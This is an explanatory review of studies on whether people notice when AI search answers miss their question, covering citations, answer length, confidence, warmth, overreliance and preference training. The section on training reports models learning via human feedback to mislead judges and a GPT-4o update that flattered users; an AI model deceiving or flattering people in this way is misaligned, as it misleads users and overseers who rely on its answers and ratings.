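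In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese read chatbot replies to a student who wanted search terms for a topic but had stated something false about it. The participants listed three search terms they would use, and rated the accuracy of the student's statement before and after reading. Even when the reply said outright that the statement was wrong, English speakers rated the statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time afterwards, and German speakers 43.8%. When the reply only hinted at the error, the figure was about 29% for both groups. Among Chinese speakers, an outright correction did not reliably change the ratings.

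The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three contained the correction, and the participants were reading for search terms. Many probably skimmed past the correction, though some may have read it and not believed it. The ratings can't distinguish between the two. So even if a corrective answer is the best possible reply to a question that contains a false assumption, the user may miss the correction or not believe it.

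### How a search page differs from a debate

Most of the differences between a searcher and a debate viewer should make a mismatch easier to notice on a search page. Unlike the viewers, a traveller who wants to catch the 9:10 asked the question and has a use for the answer. There is also no speaker to like or dislike. The traveller is unlikely to forget the question in the few seconds before the answer appears, and the query usually stays visible in the search box. The traveller can also reread the answer, like the 48 people who matched the written speech to its question.

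However, the visible query may help less than the full question did in Study 4. Rogers and Norton warned that captions in real debates are often as vague as "the economy", which could make it easier to dodge the question. A query such as "9:10 leeds sunday" is just as vague, so an answer that gives a journey time fits it quite well.

The closeness of the two questions matters more. Study 2 suggests that people notice a mismatch less often as the questions get closer, and AI systems can confuse questions that are much closer than health care and illegal drugs, such as by giving last year's Oscars in place of this year's. Even the 39% to 67% from the debates may therefore be too high for mismatches of this kind. Search engine users are also probably less on their guard than debate audiences, because people expect politicians to be evasive, while a search engine has no obvious motive for avoiding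 a question.

### Rating answers to someone else's question

Łajewska and Balog, who proposed an automatic check for missing answers, also worked with colleagues to test whether users could do without one. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) reports two experiments run in September and October 2023 with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker read ten queries with one answer to each and rated the answers on four-point scales.

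In one experiment, 96 workers rated answers to queries that were hard for retrieval systems to answer. One query came from someone who liked hiking and wanted to combine high mountains with wineries famous for Malbec, a wine they enjoyed. The correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina, and the flawed one recommended Penedès in Spain, where nobody produces Malbec. The researchers planted this error to imitate what a system might invent when its sources do not contain the answer. They also varied whether answers cited a source. When a flawed answer cited one, the cited page did not support it.

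In the other experiment, 27 workers rated answers to broad or disputed questions, such as how Watergate affected President Nixon's legacy. One version covered several viewpoints equally, another mentioned several but developed only one, and the third gave only one.

Workers noticed when answers were one-sided and rated them as less diverse and less balanced. The planted errors hardly affected their ratings for factual correctness, which were mostly threes and fours whether the answer was right or wrong. Missing or invalid sources did not lower their confidence.

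According to the preprint's text, the planted errors had no statistically significant effect on any rating, but its table gives p = 0.014 for their effect on perceived correctness, below the 0.05 threshold that Łajewska and colleagues set. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because with 960 ratings, a p-value of 0.014 corresponds to an effect that explains about 0.5% of the variation in the scores. The effect of the errors also differed between queries, so workers may have caught some errors and missed others.

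These planted errors were false answers that still addressed the question, such as "Go to Penedès", and most workers knew little about the topics. Their failure to notice such errors is therefore weak evidence about whether people notice mismatches, which should be easier to catch. The experiment on one-sided answers is more relevant, because a reader can sometimes see from the question and answer alone that a side is missing.

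But the form included direct questions about how diverse and balanced each answer was, which prompted workers to look. Someone reading an AI Overview about Watergate has no such prompt and will probably notice less. People can also notice a gap and still be satisfied. In the experiment with planted errors, 156 comments mentioned missing or incomplete information, and 96 of those came with a high satisfaction rating.

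### Asking a persona something it has no data on

Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *You Always Get an Answer*, had people put questions to a system themselves. The system played two personas, Linda and Mark, fictional characters who each stand for a group of people. It had built them from a survey of about 10,000 Americans on their attitudes to AI. The 54 participants, most of them researchers or engineers, imagined that they worked for an AI company and had to find out seven things from a persona. One of the seven was how the persona felt about generative AI in social media writing. The survey had not covered this, so the correct choice on the answer sheet was "No answer".

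The system made up a plausible answer for 28 of the participants, and 16 of them got the question wrong, compared with one of the other 26. A plain statement that the survey had no data on the subject helped. Of the 39 participants who saw one, 33 answered correctly, compared with 4 of the 15 who didn't see one. The two groups overlap because 14 participants got both a made-up answer and a statement that the data were missing.

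Some of the made-up answers addressed a different question. In one, the persona answered a similar question about the programs that social media companies use to find false information. A few participants noticed such mismatches as they thought aloud. One complained that the question had been about generative AI and social media, "not about facial recognition and databases". Other made-up answers did address the question. One persona said that its group was not very familiar with generative AI in social media writing and had no strong opinion on it. A participant who then chose "Not sure" had read the answer correctly and could not have known that the system had invented it.

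The 16 errors out of 28 therefore include both unnoticed mismatches and false answers that nobody could have spotted from the text, so the true failure rate for mismatches alone is probably lower. With only 28 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to just over 70%, even if all the cases had been alike. Participants typed the question and could see it on a second monitor while they read the reply, and in these two respects the setting is more like search than a debate is. But they had an advantage over searchers, because their answer sheet listed "No answer" as an option. Participants with more chatbot experience did no better than the rest.

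### Answers that drop a requirement

The closest test of a pure mismatch between question and answer is *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026). Its 180 participants made everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Each decision came with three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. Each participant got three recommendations of about 200 words, and two of them each broke one requirement. For instance, someone who needed a smart lock installed within a week was recommended one that would take two weeks to arrive. The assistant's product claims all agreed with its sources, so participants could find the fault just by comparing the recommendation with the requirements.

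Participants could accept a recommendation unchanged or write down what they wanted changed. In the basic version of the experiment, they named the broken requirement in 38% of the faulty recommendations and accepted 39% of them unchanged. When the researchers explained the faults at the end, participants said they had noticed 50% of them. Hindsight probably inflates the 50% figure, and the 38% figure leaves out people who noticed a fault but didn't write it down, so the true rate is likely between the two. Almost no participants reported a fault that wasn't there.

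In another version, the assistant first asked two questions about the participant's preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. These participants felt better understood and spent less time reading, and they accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged. They named the broken requirement 23% of the time when the assistant had asked about that part of the decision, and 37% of the time when it had not. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a matter as settled once they have discussed it. The recommendations also followed the preferences participants had just given, which may have made those parts look right.

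A small pilot study supports the idea that mismatches are easier to notice than false statements. Each of 21 people saw one recommendation that broke a requirement and one that contradicted its source. Six of them noticed the broken requirement, and one noticed the false statement.

A recommendation that breaks one requirement is much like the answer "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays", which leaves out the "9:10". Both would suit someone whose request had one condition fewer. The experiment's instructions made broken requirements easier to notice than in an ordinary search, because they told participants to check each recommendation against the requirements, and few searchers check so deliberately. But the traveller has only one question and will miss lunch if the answer is wrong. Noticing was harder for participants in that respect, because they had to keep track of three requirements they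 had not written, for a decision that would not affect them.

A reasonable guess is that between a third and a half of users notice close mismatches of this kind. The share should be much higher for obvious mismatches, such as giving a journey time when the user asked whether a train runs, but none of these experiments measured it for a search page.

### Signs of noticing in real conversations

Records of ordinary chatbot use avoid the artificial tasks, but they show only what users typed. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had language models label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The models labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Potts and Sudhof call one of the most common patterns the "silent mismatch", in which the chatbot pursues a different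 goal from the user's, but plausibly enough that neither mentions it.

Users may have noticed some of the 79% of failures that drew no visible reaction. Nearly two thirds of the conversations consisted of a single message and a reply, and a user who sees that a reply is useless may just close the window. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without a visible reaction was 50%. The researchers also gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which suggests that users now get far fewer bad answers. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, as expected, because no user saw the new replies.

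In a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) compared users in about 27,000 conversations by how skilfully they worked with the chatbot. The most skilled users reacted visibly to 59% of failures, compared with 12% for the least skilled. Some of this gap is true by definition, because the skill labels depended partly on whether users questioned and refined the replies, which also makes a failure visible. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that people who check answers catch more mismatches. The most skilled users also set harder tasks, and the labelling models found failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled.

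A smaller study, *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025), had a more encouraging result. People asked a chatbot about privacy policies, and the researchers reviewed all 368 of its replies. The chatbot had misunderstood the question in four of them. Users typically found these misunderstandings easy to spot and corrected them with a follow-up question. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they fit the expectation that people will usually notice a clear mismatch when they use a chatbot to find information.

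## What people go by when they judge an answer

Readers who neither check an answer nor compare it with their question have to rely on cues, which are easily seen features that people associate with good answers, such as links to sources, length, and a confident or friendly tone. A cue is informative only if good answers have it more often than bad ones. Most experiments on cues measured how much people trusted an answer or whether they noticed that it was false, and very few measured whether they noticed that it didn't address the question.

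### Citations

A citation suggests that a claim can be checked. It is a good sign when writers cite only what they have read and expect someone to look it up, but readers can't safely assume either. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models on computer science topics and found that all of them invented citations, at rates from 14% to 95%. In a survey in the same paper, 41.5% of the 94 researchers who gave valid answers admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

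AI search systems link to pages they have retrieved, so a cited page usually exists, though it may not support the claim it is cited for. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four early systems and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which roughly 30% of the claims from even a leading system lacked support. For AI Overviews in 2026, Xu and colleagues put the share of unsupported claims at 11%. The audits used different questions and standards, but citations have probably become more reliable.

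Readers can learn little from the presence of links, because most overviews have them. Aral and colleagues found references in 92% of Google's AI answers on subjects other than Covid, but in only 50% of those on Covid, so a lack of links may reflect how Google treats a topic rather than the quality of the answer. Readers would have to open the cited pages to learn more, and even that has limits, since Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well an overview's citations supported it and how accurate it was.

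Links raise trust in an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links that a web search had found for the answer, and others got links from other people's questions. Answers with citations earned more trust, and five links did no better than one. People trusted answers less when the links came from other people's questions, so they did notice something about quality. However, the effect was small, with the number of citations accounting for less than 1% of the variation in trust. The statistical test also treated about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

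Participants checked links in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%, even when moving the mouse over a citation to reveal its web address counted as checking. Those who checked trusted the answer less, but checking may not have lowered their trust, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check. When participants had checked a random link, they trusted the answer no more than participants trusted answers without citations.

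In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed text from AI Overviews on nine topics to 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. References increased both trust in the answer and willingness to share it with a friend, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones. The increase was statistically reliable on only three topics: inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI. It was larger among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology.

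The two experiments gave different results on whether people react to the quality of links, probably because participants could spot the bad links without clicking in only one of them. In that experiment the links came from unrelated questions, so a web address about football could appear under an answer about the moon. The other used invented references, and an invented reference on inflation looks real until somebody clicks it. The links under an AI Overview are more like the invented references, because the system retrieved them for a related query and they look relevant.

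Votes from ordinary use also suggest that people don't distinguish good links from bad. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a site where people typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers collected about 12,000 votes and estimated a weight for how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. The weight was 0.29 for claims with a supporting link and 0.27 for claims with an irrelevant link. At either weight, an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature should win about 57% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer. Both estimates come from only about 800 conversations. They are also correlations, and systems that cite more may write better answers in ways the researchers did not measure.

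None of these studies varied whether the answer addressed the question. A link probably also makes an answer more convincing when it addresses a similar question instead of the one the user asked. For example, "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays" could cite the right timetable even if the user had asked something else about the trains.

### Length and thoroughness

A long answer suggests that its writer knows the subject and has covered all of it. Length is informative when a question has many parts, because a two-sentence reply can't address them all, but much less so when the question has a short answer. Voters in Miroyan and colleagues' study seemed to make this distinction. Length had a weight of 0.33 across all questions but only 0.16 when people were looking up a fact. With these weights, the longer of two otherwise equal answers would get about 58% of the votes overall and 54% for factual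 questions.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effect of explanation length by itself. Participants read a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated how likely each was to be correct. The answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were in the answer, but they became no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

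*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) examined how programmers judged thorough, well-written text. Its results are dated because the answers came from GPT-3.5, but it is one of the few studies of the cues people use in which some of the faulty answers didn't address the question. The researchers first compared 517 ChatGPT answers with accepted human answers on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers. They found errors in 52% of the ChatGPT answers, and just over half of those incorrect answers involved misunderstandings of the question. For example, someone who asked about the differences between three settings that control access to parts of a Java program got a long explanation of the concepts behind them that left out the differences.

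Twelve programmers then judged pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. Although they could run the code or search most of the web to check the answers, they overlooked incorrect ones 39% of the time. In interviews, seven said the logical explanations and the complete, readable solutions had persuaded them. The twelve programmers preferred the ChatGPT answer about a third of the time, and around three quarters of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. That proportion overstates the problem, because the researchers had chosen eight questions of which ChatGPT had answered five incorrectly. The study does not separately report how often the programmers caught mismatches. With only 12 people, the 39% is a rough estimate.

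### Confident wording and calibration

People usually sound surer when they know something, so a confident tone is a useful cue in conversation. For a language model to offer the same cue, its wording would have to vary with its chance of being right. The usual measure of this is calibration, the match between how confident people are in an answer and how often such answers are right. Suppose a user rates 100 answers, being 90% sure of some and 60% sure of the rest:

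| How sure the user is | Answers | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The user is well calibrated on the second group and overconfident on the first. Weighting the gap in each group by the group's size gives the calibration error:

(60/100) × |0.90 − 0.80| + (40/100) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.06

A second user might give every answer a 72% chance of being correct. Since 72 of the 100 are correct, this user's calibration error is zero, yet the ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination. They take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and calculate how often the user was surer of the correct one, with ties counting as half. The first user scores 0.62 and the second 0.50, the score expected from guessing.

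When participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study read the models' usual explanations, they scored about 0.59 to 0.60, a little worse than the first user. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. So the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but the wording of their explanations did not reflect it.

Participants were also overconfident on the exam questions. Some of that may come from the study's design. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 55% of the exam questions correctly, so anyone who expected their usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. This doesn't affect the discrimination scores, which don't depend on how many answers are correct.

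Qualifiers can help if they match the model's internal probability. In a second experiment, the models began their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their confidence accordingly. Among only the ratings in which the wording happened to match that probability, both calibration and discrimination were better than with the normal explanations. But participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most knew too little about the subjects, and when they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

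Li and Aral highlighted low-confidence text in orange and, in one version, high-confidence text in green. Both versions lowered trust, but this does not show whether the colours helped anyone tell weak passages from reliable ones.

Better calibration would do little against mismatches. A system could be justifiably 99% sure that trains to Leeds run on Sundays and say so confidently, but the traveller would still learn nothing about the 9:10. To help, a system would have to estimate how likely it is to have answered the question, which none of these experiments tested.

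### A friendly tone

A chatbot's warmth has no obvious connection with its accuracy. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. A warm chatbot gave the same answers as a neutral one but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

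Making the chatbot warmer roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it when it was wrong. The effect was about as large when the chatbot was right, but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth seems to make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right. The evidence is moderate, because the result for wrong answers had a p-value of 0.03 and the effect was not significant when all answers were combined. Participants also rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, so the study compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one.

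The chatbot's warmth did not change whether people checked its answers. That depended mostly on the person. 82 participants visited web pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. They did better than others when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

Several questions were hard because sources met only some of their conditions. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the wrong version of the chatbot's answer named the *Anopheles* mosquito. That answers a similar question, about which kind of animal kills the most people, and a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch without looking anything up. The analysis of warmth pools all six questions, so it mixes this mismatched answer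 with answers that were simply false.

### Feeling sure of a wrong answer

People also judge an answer by how the system has performed so far. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people questions about news and history videos, such as which gallery the Louvre thieves had broken into. Participants could watch the videos, and most could also ask an AI assistant that had processed them. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the third without warning.

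In that third round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video were right only about 20% of the time. People who had skipped the relevant part of the longer videos were right about half the time without an assistant, so the deceptive assistant was worse than no help. Accuracy fell by only 5 to 9 percentage points among those who had watched the relevant part. Yet average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 in every condition and was only slightly lower among people who had not watched.

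This is overreliance: accepting an AI system's wrong output when checking would have revealed the error. Participants could have opened the video with one click. But the experiment measured whether people detected false statements, not whether they could tell if an answer addressed their question. An answer that names the wrong gallery still addresses the question, and nothing in its text shows that it is wrong. Two rounds of good answers had also given participants a reason to trust the assistant. Some did become suspicious, and the share who asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part rose from 8% to 16% for short videos and from 10% to 14% for longer ones.

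Using an assistant may also affect how people see their own ability. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 300 people plan events such as a camping trip, and gave a randomly chosen half of them AI advice for two of the four events. The advice raised confidence in the AI, but there is only thin evidence for the researchers' conclusion that it also raised people's confidence in themselves. Average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice. The pattern did differ, plausibly because people who started out unsure gained a little confidence from the advice, while those who started out sure lost a little. There was no sign of an effect when they planned a later event without help. In an earlier experiment, where people could choose whether to get advice, self-confidence rose more among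 those who declined it.

The same experiment has a firmer result on incomplete answers. The researchers removed three important steps from each piece of advice. People who got the advice included 18% of these missing steps in their plans, compared with 25% among people who planned alone. The plans made with advice were still more complete overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer against 44%. But the advice made people less likely to think of the steps it left out. An AI Overview that covers one part of a question could likewise make users less likely to think of the other parts.

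### When cues are good enough

Going by cues is often reasonable. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons in Miroyan and colleagues' study, they agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some disagreement is expected because only the person who asked the question knows exactly what they wanted. The programmers who overlooked 39% of incorrect answers still rightly gave the human answers higher average scores for correctness, 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2. Cues help people judge answers on average, but they aren't reliable enough to show whether a particular answer is good.

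People also benefit from trusting a good assistant. In the video experiment, the helpful version raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points among people who had not watched the relevant part, and the deceptive version lowered it by 29 to 32. Because these gains and losses are about equal, someone who never watched would be more accurate on average with the assistant if it was honest somewhat more than half the time. This estimate is rough because participants chose whether to watch, but real assistants are right far more often than that. The helpful assistant also saved people about 10% of their time with short videos and 25% with longer ones.

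Checking every answer is slow by comparison. If 91% of answers are correct, as Oumi found for AI Overviews on hard factual questions, a user has to check about 11 answers to find one error, which takes 22 minutes at two minutes per answer. Checking is worth that time for a child's dose of ibuprofen, but not for most trivia.

Checking doesn't always work, either. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but people who visited more ordinary web pages were not. Web sources conflict on the questions used, so a search could easily turn up the same wrong answer. Some participants also rejected correct answers because they assumed the question was too hard for a chatbot.

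Checking whether an answer is true takes this effort, but looking for the "9:10" in the reply takes only a few seconds, so even a user who sensibly trusts the system on facts has good reason to look.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

Companies that run AI systems can easily ask users whether they liked an answer, but a mismatch with the question lowers satisfaction only if the user notices it. The experiments on dropped requirements suggest that between a third and a half of users notice a close mismatch. If so, at least half of such answers will be rated as highly as if they had addressed the question. Users who do notice may still be satisfied, since many of the people who told Łajewska and colleagues that an answer lacked information also reported high satisfaction.

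Users can rate an answer before they learn whether it is true. A traveller who asks on Friday whether the 9:10 runs on Sundays can rate a false "yes" that day but won't find out until Sunday that there is no train. Good answers can also disappoint. A cheerful but false "yes" is likely to please more people than "No, the 9:10 doesn't run on Sundays" or "I couldn't find Sunday times for the 9:10", even though the last may be the best possible reply if the question can't be answered.

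Ratings can influence other users. Li and Aral showed some participants the percentage of earlier users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. These figures were random, between 5% and 35% in one version and between 65% and 95% in the other. People still trusted answers with the low figures less.

### Training on what people prefer

Ratings matter more when developers use them to train a system. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. If people overlook a fault, the training does nothing to discourage it. A traveller who prefers "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays", without noticing that it leaves out the 9:10, helps teach the system to answer that way.

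Training can also make links and length less informative. Miroyan and colleagues' estimates suggest that irrelevant links win almost as many votes as supporting ones. If so, training a system only on such votes does little to reward finding the right page. It rewards adding links and length to weak answers as well as good ones, so readers can tell less about an answer's quality from either. Liu, Zhang and Liang found in 2023 that, among four systems, those whose answers seemed more useful to raters tended to have less accurate citations, although four systems are too few to establish a general rule.

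In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human preferences and gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. Because people were judging false answers under time pressure, the experiment does not show how training affects mismatches between question and answer. However, a few minutes is longer than most people spend on an AI Overview.

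A similar problem later appeared in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, a few days after releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

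## Reading one answer compared with reading a list of results

A traveller who searches for "9:10 leeds sunday" might get a list of results that includes the rail operator's timetable, a ticket seller, a notice about engineering work and the kick-off time of a football match. They have to judge whether each result could answer their question, and they expect several to be useless. When the system generates an answer instead, it has already selected what to show. The traveller only has to judge whether that text answers their question, but nothing on the page prompts them to do so.

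This difference suggests people should notice mismatches more often in a list, but experiments have rarely tested that directly. Most have compared how quickly and accurately people complete a task with each format, how many sources they open and how satisfied they are.

### What each format shows the reader

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) set out the strengths of each format in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. A list names its sources and links directly to them, so the traveller can prefer the rail operator to an unknown website. It can also reveal disagreement, such as when the ticket seller lists a 9:10 train on Sundays and the operator doesn't. A generated answer may mention only one of the two timetables, and the traveller can't see which pages the system rejected.

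Lists take more work, however, because the excerpts often lack the answer and readers have to open several pages, search within them and combine what they find. Search engines have also tended to handle long queries badly, so people have had to split complicated questions into simple ones. A generated answer can address a whole question at once, but it gives readers fewer clues about where the information comes from. According to Chapekis and colleagues, an AI Overview on a desktop highlights up to three sources beside the text, while a phone may show none until the user taps "Show more".

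Aral and colleagues tried to measure how much variety readers lose. They turned each excerpt in a list, and each sentence or bullet point in an AI Overview, into an embedding. For every pair within the same list or overview, they subtracted the cosine similarity of the two embeddings from 1, then averaged the results. AI Overviews had less variety than lists in every category of query.

But irrelevant results also raise this measure. Suppose three excerpts about Sunday trains to Leeds have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their variety is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. If the football fixture replaces one of them, the cosines might become 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and variety rises to 0.6, although the list is less useful. Sentences from a single text are also likely to resemble one another more than excerpts from different websites. The lower score for AI Overviews therefore doesn't show how many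 relevant viewpoints they leave out.

Long before AI Overviews, search engines offered a format between a single generated answer and a list of results. A featured snippet is a passage that Google takes from one web page and displays prominently, usually above the other results. The search engine chooses what to show, as it does with a generated answer, but the snippet keeps the page's wording and names the page, so the reader knows whose statement it is and can open the page for context. A snippet can still come from a page about the wrong year, but it can't combine pages about two different people called John Marsh. Chapekis and colleagues cite earlier research which found that snippets and similar features can attract attention, reduce clicks and influence what people find credible, so some of the effects of AI Overviews are older than generative AI.

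In 2020, Martin Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein called the choice between convenience and diligence "the dilemma of the direct answer". A direct answer saves the user from comparing sources, but comparing them is also how the user would discover that the answer was wrong or incomplete.

### Faster, and as accurate when the system is right

The clearest comparison is a spring 2023 experiment reported in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 90 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose delivery vehicles for an imaginary business. In each of five tasks, participants decided which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length. One group used a search engine that returned links, and the other used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5. For the last task, the researchers picked a car that the model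 tended to get wrong.

| Measure | Search engine | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices in the four easy tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices in the last task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The difference between 92% and 95% could easily be due to chance, so AI search halved the time people needed without a clear loss of accuracy when the model was right. People using AI search did much worse in the last task. Of the 51 people in that group, 27 received a wrong reply, and all 27 chose the wrong car without trying another query. Both groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

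The instructions defined cargo space as the space with the rear seats folded down, but the model tended to answer a similar question by giving the figure for the Toyota 4Runner with the seats up. A careful reader could have caught the mismatch if the reply mentioned the seats, but nobody could have caught it from a reply that gave only a number for "cargo space". People using the search engine had a better chance of noticing the difference, because a car's specification page often lists both figures.

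How people asked also mattered. Most people who sent a single query and got a wrong reply had pasted in the researchers' question word for word. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all got accurate replies and chose correctly. They may have asked for each measurement separately, as people often do with a search engine.

The experiment shows how people behave when an answer is wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens now. It used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models, the tool gave no sources, and the researchers chose the last task because the model was likely to fail.

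In a second experiment, all participants used AI search, and some saw measurements coloured according to the model's confidence. Spatharioti and colleagues report that the colours helped people spot incorrect information substantially more often and make better decisions. But these colours, like other signals of confidence, can't show whether an answer addresses the question.

Other experiments found similar average accuracy with less effort. In one that Yazan and colleagues summarize, people completed 24 tasks with Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search. They did equally well with both but felt more successful with the chatbot. NIM's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making* describes a larger experiment in which 1,503 Americans chose a smartphone or theme park using either ChatGPT or Google, and could also visit other websites. Yazan and colleagues discuss what appears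 to be the same experiment, by Kaiser and colleagues, in which chatbot users visited fewer websites but chose just as well.

Averages like these can hide what happens when the system is wrong. If most answers are correct, the average will make AI search look safe even if people accept nearly every wrong one. In a fact-checking experiment, also summarized by Yazan and colleagues, people who read ChatGPT's explanations worked faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall, but they were less accurate when the explanation was wrong.

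### The effect of a conversational reply

A generated answer differs from a list of results because it selects the material and presents it as a reply. Anderl and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of presentation in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. Across two experiments, 1,222 people received the same information from what seemed to be a chatbot, a voice assistant or an online encyclopedia. For half the topics, the researchers had added false statements or contradictions.

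Yazan and colleagues found that people judged information more credible in conversational form than in an encyclopedia article. The conversational form also made inaccuracies harder to detect. Since an encyclopedia article is also a single continuous text, the effect can't come from having fewer sources to choose from. The finding fits the idea that readers bring the habits of conversation to a generated answer, including the assumption that a reply is relevant. But the researchers did not test whether people would notice that a reply didn't address the question.

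### How people check each format

In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) had 21 people with specialist knowledge put questions from their own fields to Google and to one AI search system (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat). Most were doctoral students, researchers or industry experts. They thought aloud while a researcher watched over a video call.

On Google, participants moved the mouse over an average of 12 sources and opened about four. With the AI systems, they moved it over two and opened about one. Comparing these numbers directly overstates the difference in checking, because the AI systems displayed only 4.3 sources on average, so two was nearly half of what was available. People also usually have to open a Google result to get an answer, whereas opening a source behind a generated answer is an extra step.

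The participants' comments are better evidence about mismatches. All 21 found the generated answers too thin, and 17 raised concerns about how little input they had, including that the system guessed at the context of a question when it could have asked. One participant thought the sources were right but that the answer "did not manage to go to the expected answers at all". So experts do notice some mismatches when they ask about their own subject and a researcher has asked them to comment. The study did not count how many they missed, and someone searching alone on an unfamiliar subject will probably notice fewer.

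Participants also asked questions about public debates, worded to support or oppose their own views, such as "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?" They opened an average of 0.5 of the sources cited in the generated answer when the question matched their view, and 1.7 when it went against their view. Nineteen of the 21 participants complained that answers were one-sided, and some found that the cited pages covered both sides. A list of results might have shown them both sides before they opened any pages.

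Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, observed how people's checking changes between Google and Bing Chat. In the summer of 2023, 30 adults used both to advise an imaginary friend on whether to buy an expensive juice "detox" kit. They then researched a second topic of their choice, such as Ritalin for children or radiation from internet routers.

On Google, all 30 participants consulted at least three sources, and 23 went to official ones such as the health ministry, even when these weren't the first results. With Bing Chat, half the participants opened the cited pages, mainly to check whether the chatbot had summarized them accurately. They did not look for independent sources that agreed, and no participant asked the chatbot why it had chosen the sources it cited. Twelve said they judged the chatbot by the kinds of sites it cited, and about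 the same number trusted it because they thought machines were more objective or knew more than people.

Checking a summary against its sources can reveal an unsupported claim, but it won't necessarily show whether the summary answers the question. If a traveller asks whether the 9:10 to Leeds runs on Sundays, the answer "Trains to Leeds run on Sundays" would match its sources without settling whether the 9:10 does. With a list of Google results, the traveller would probably have opened the timetable to look for the 9:10.

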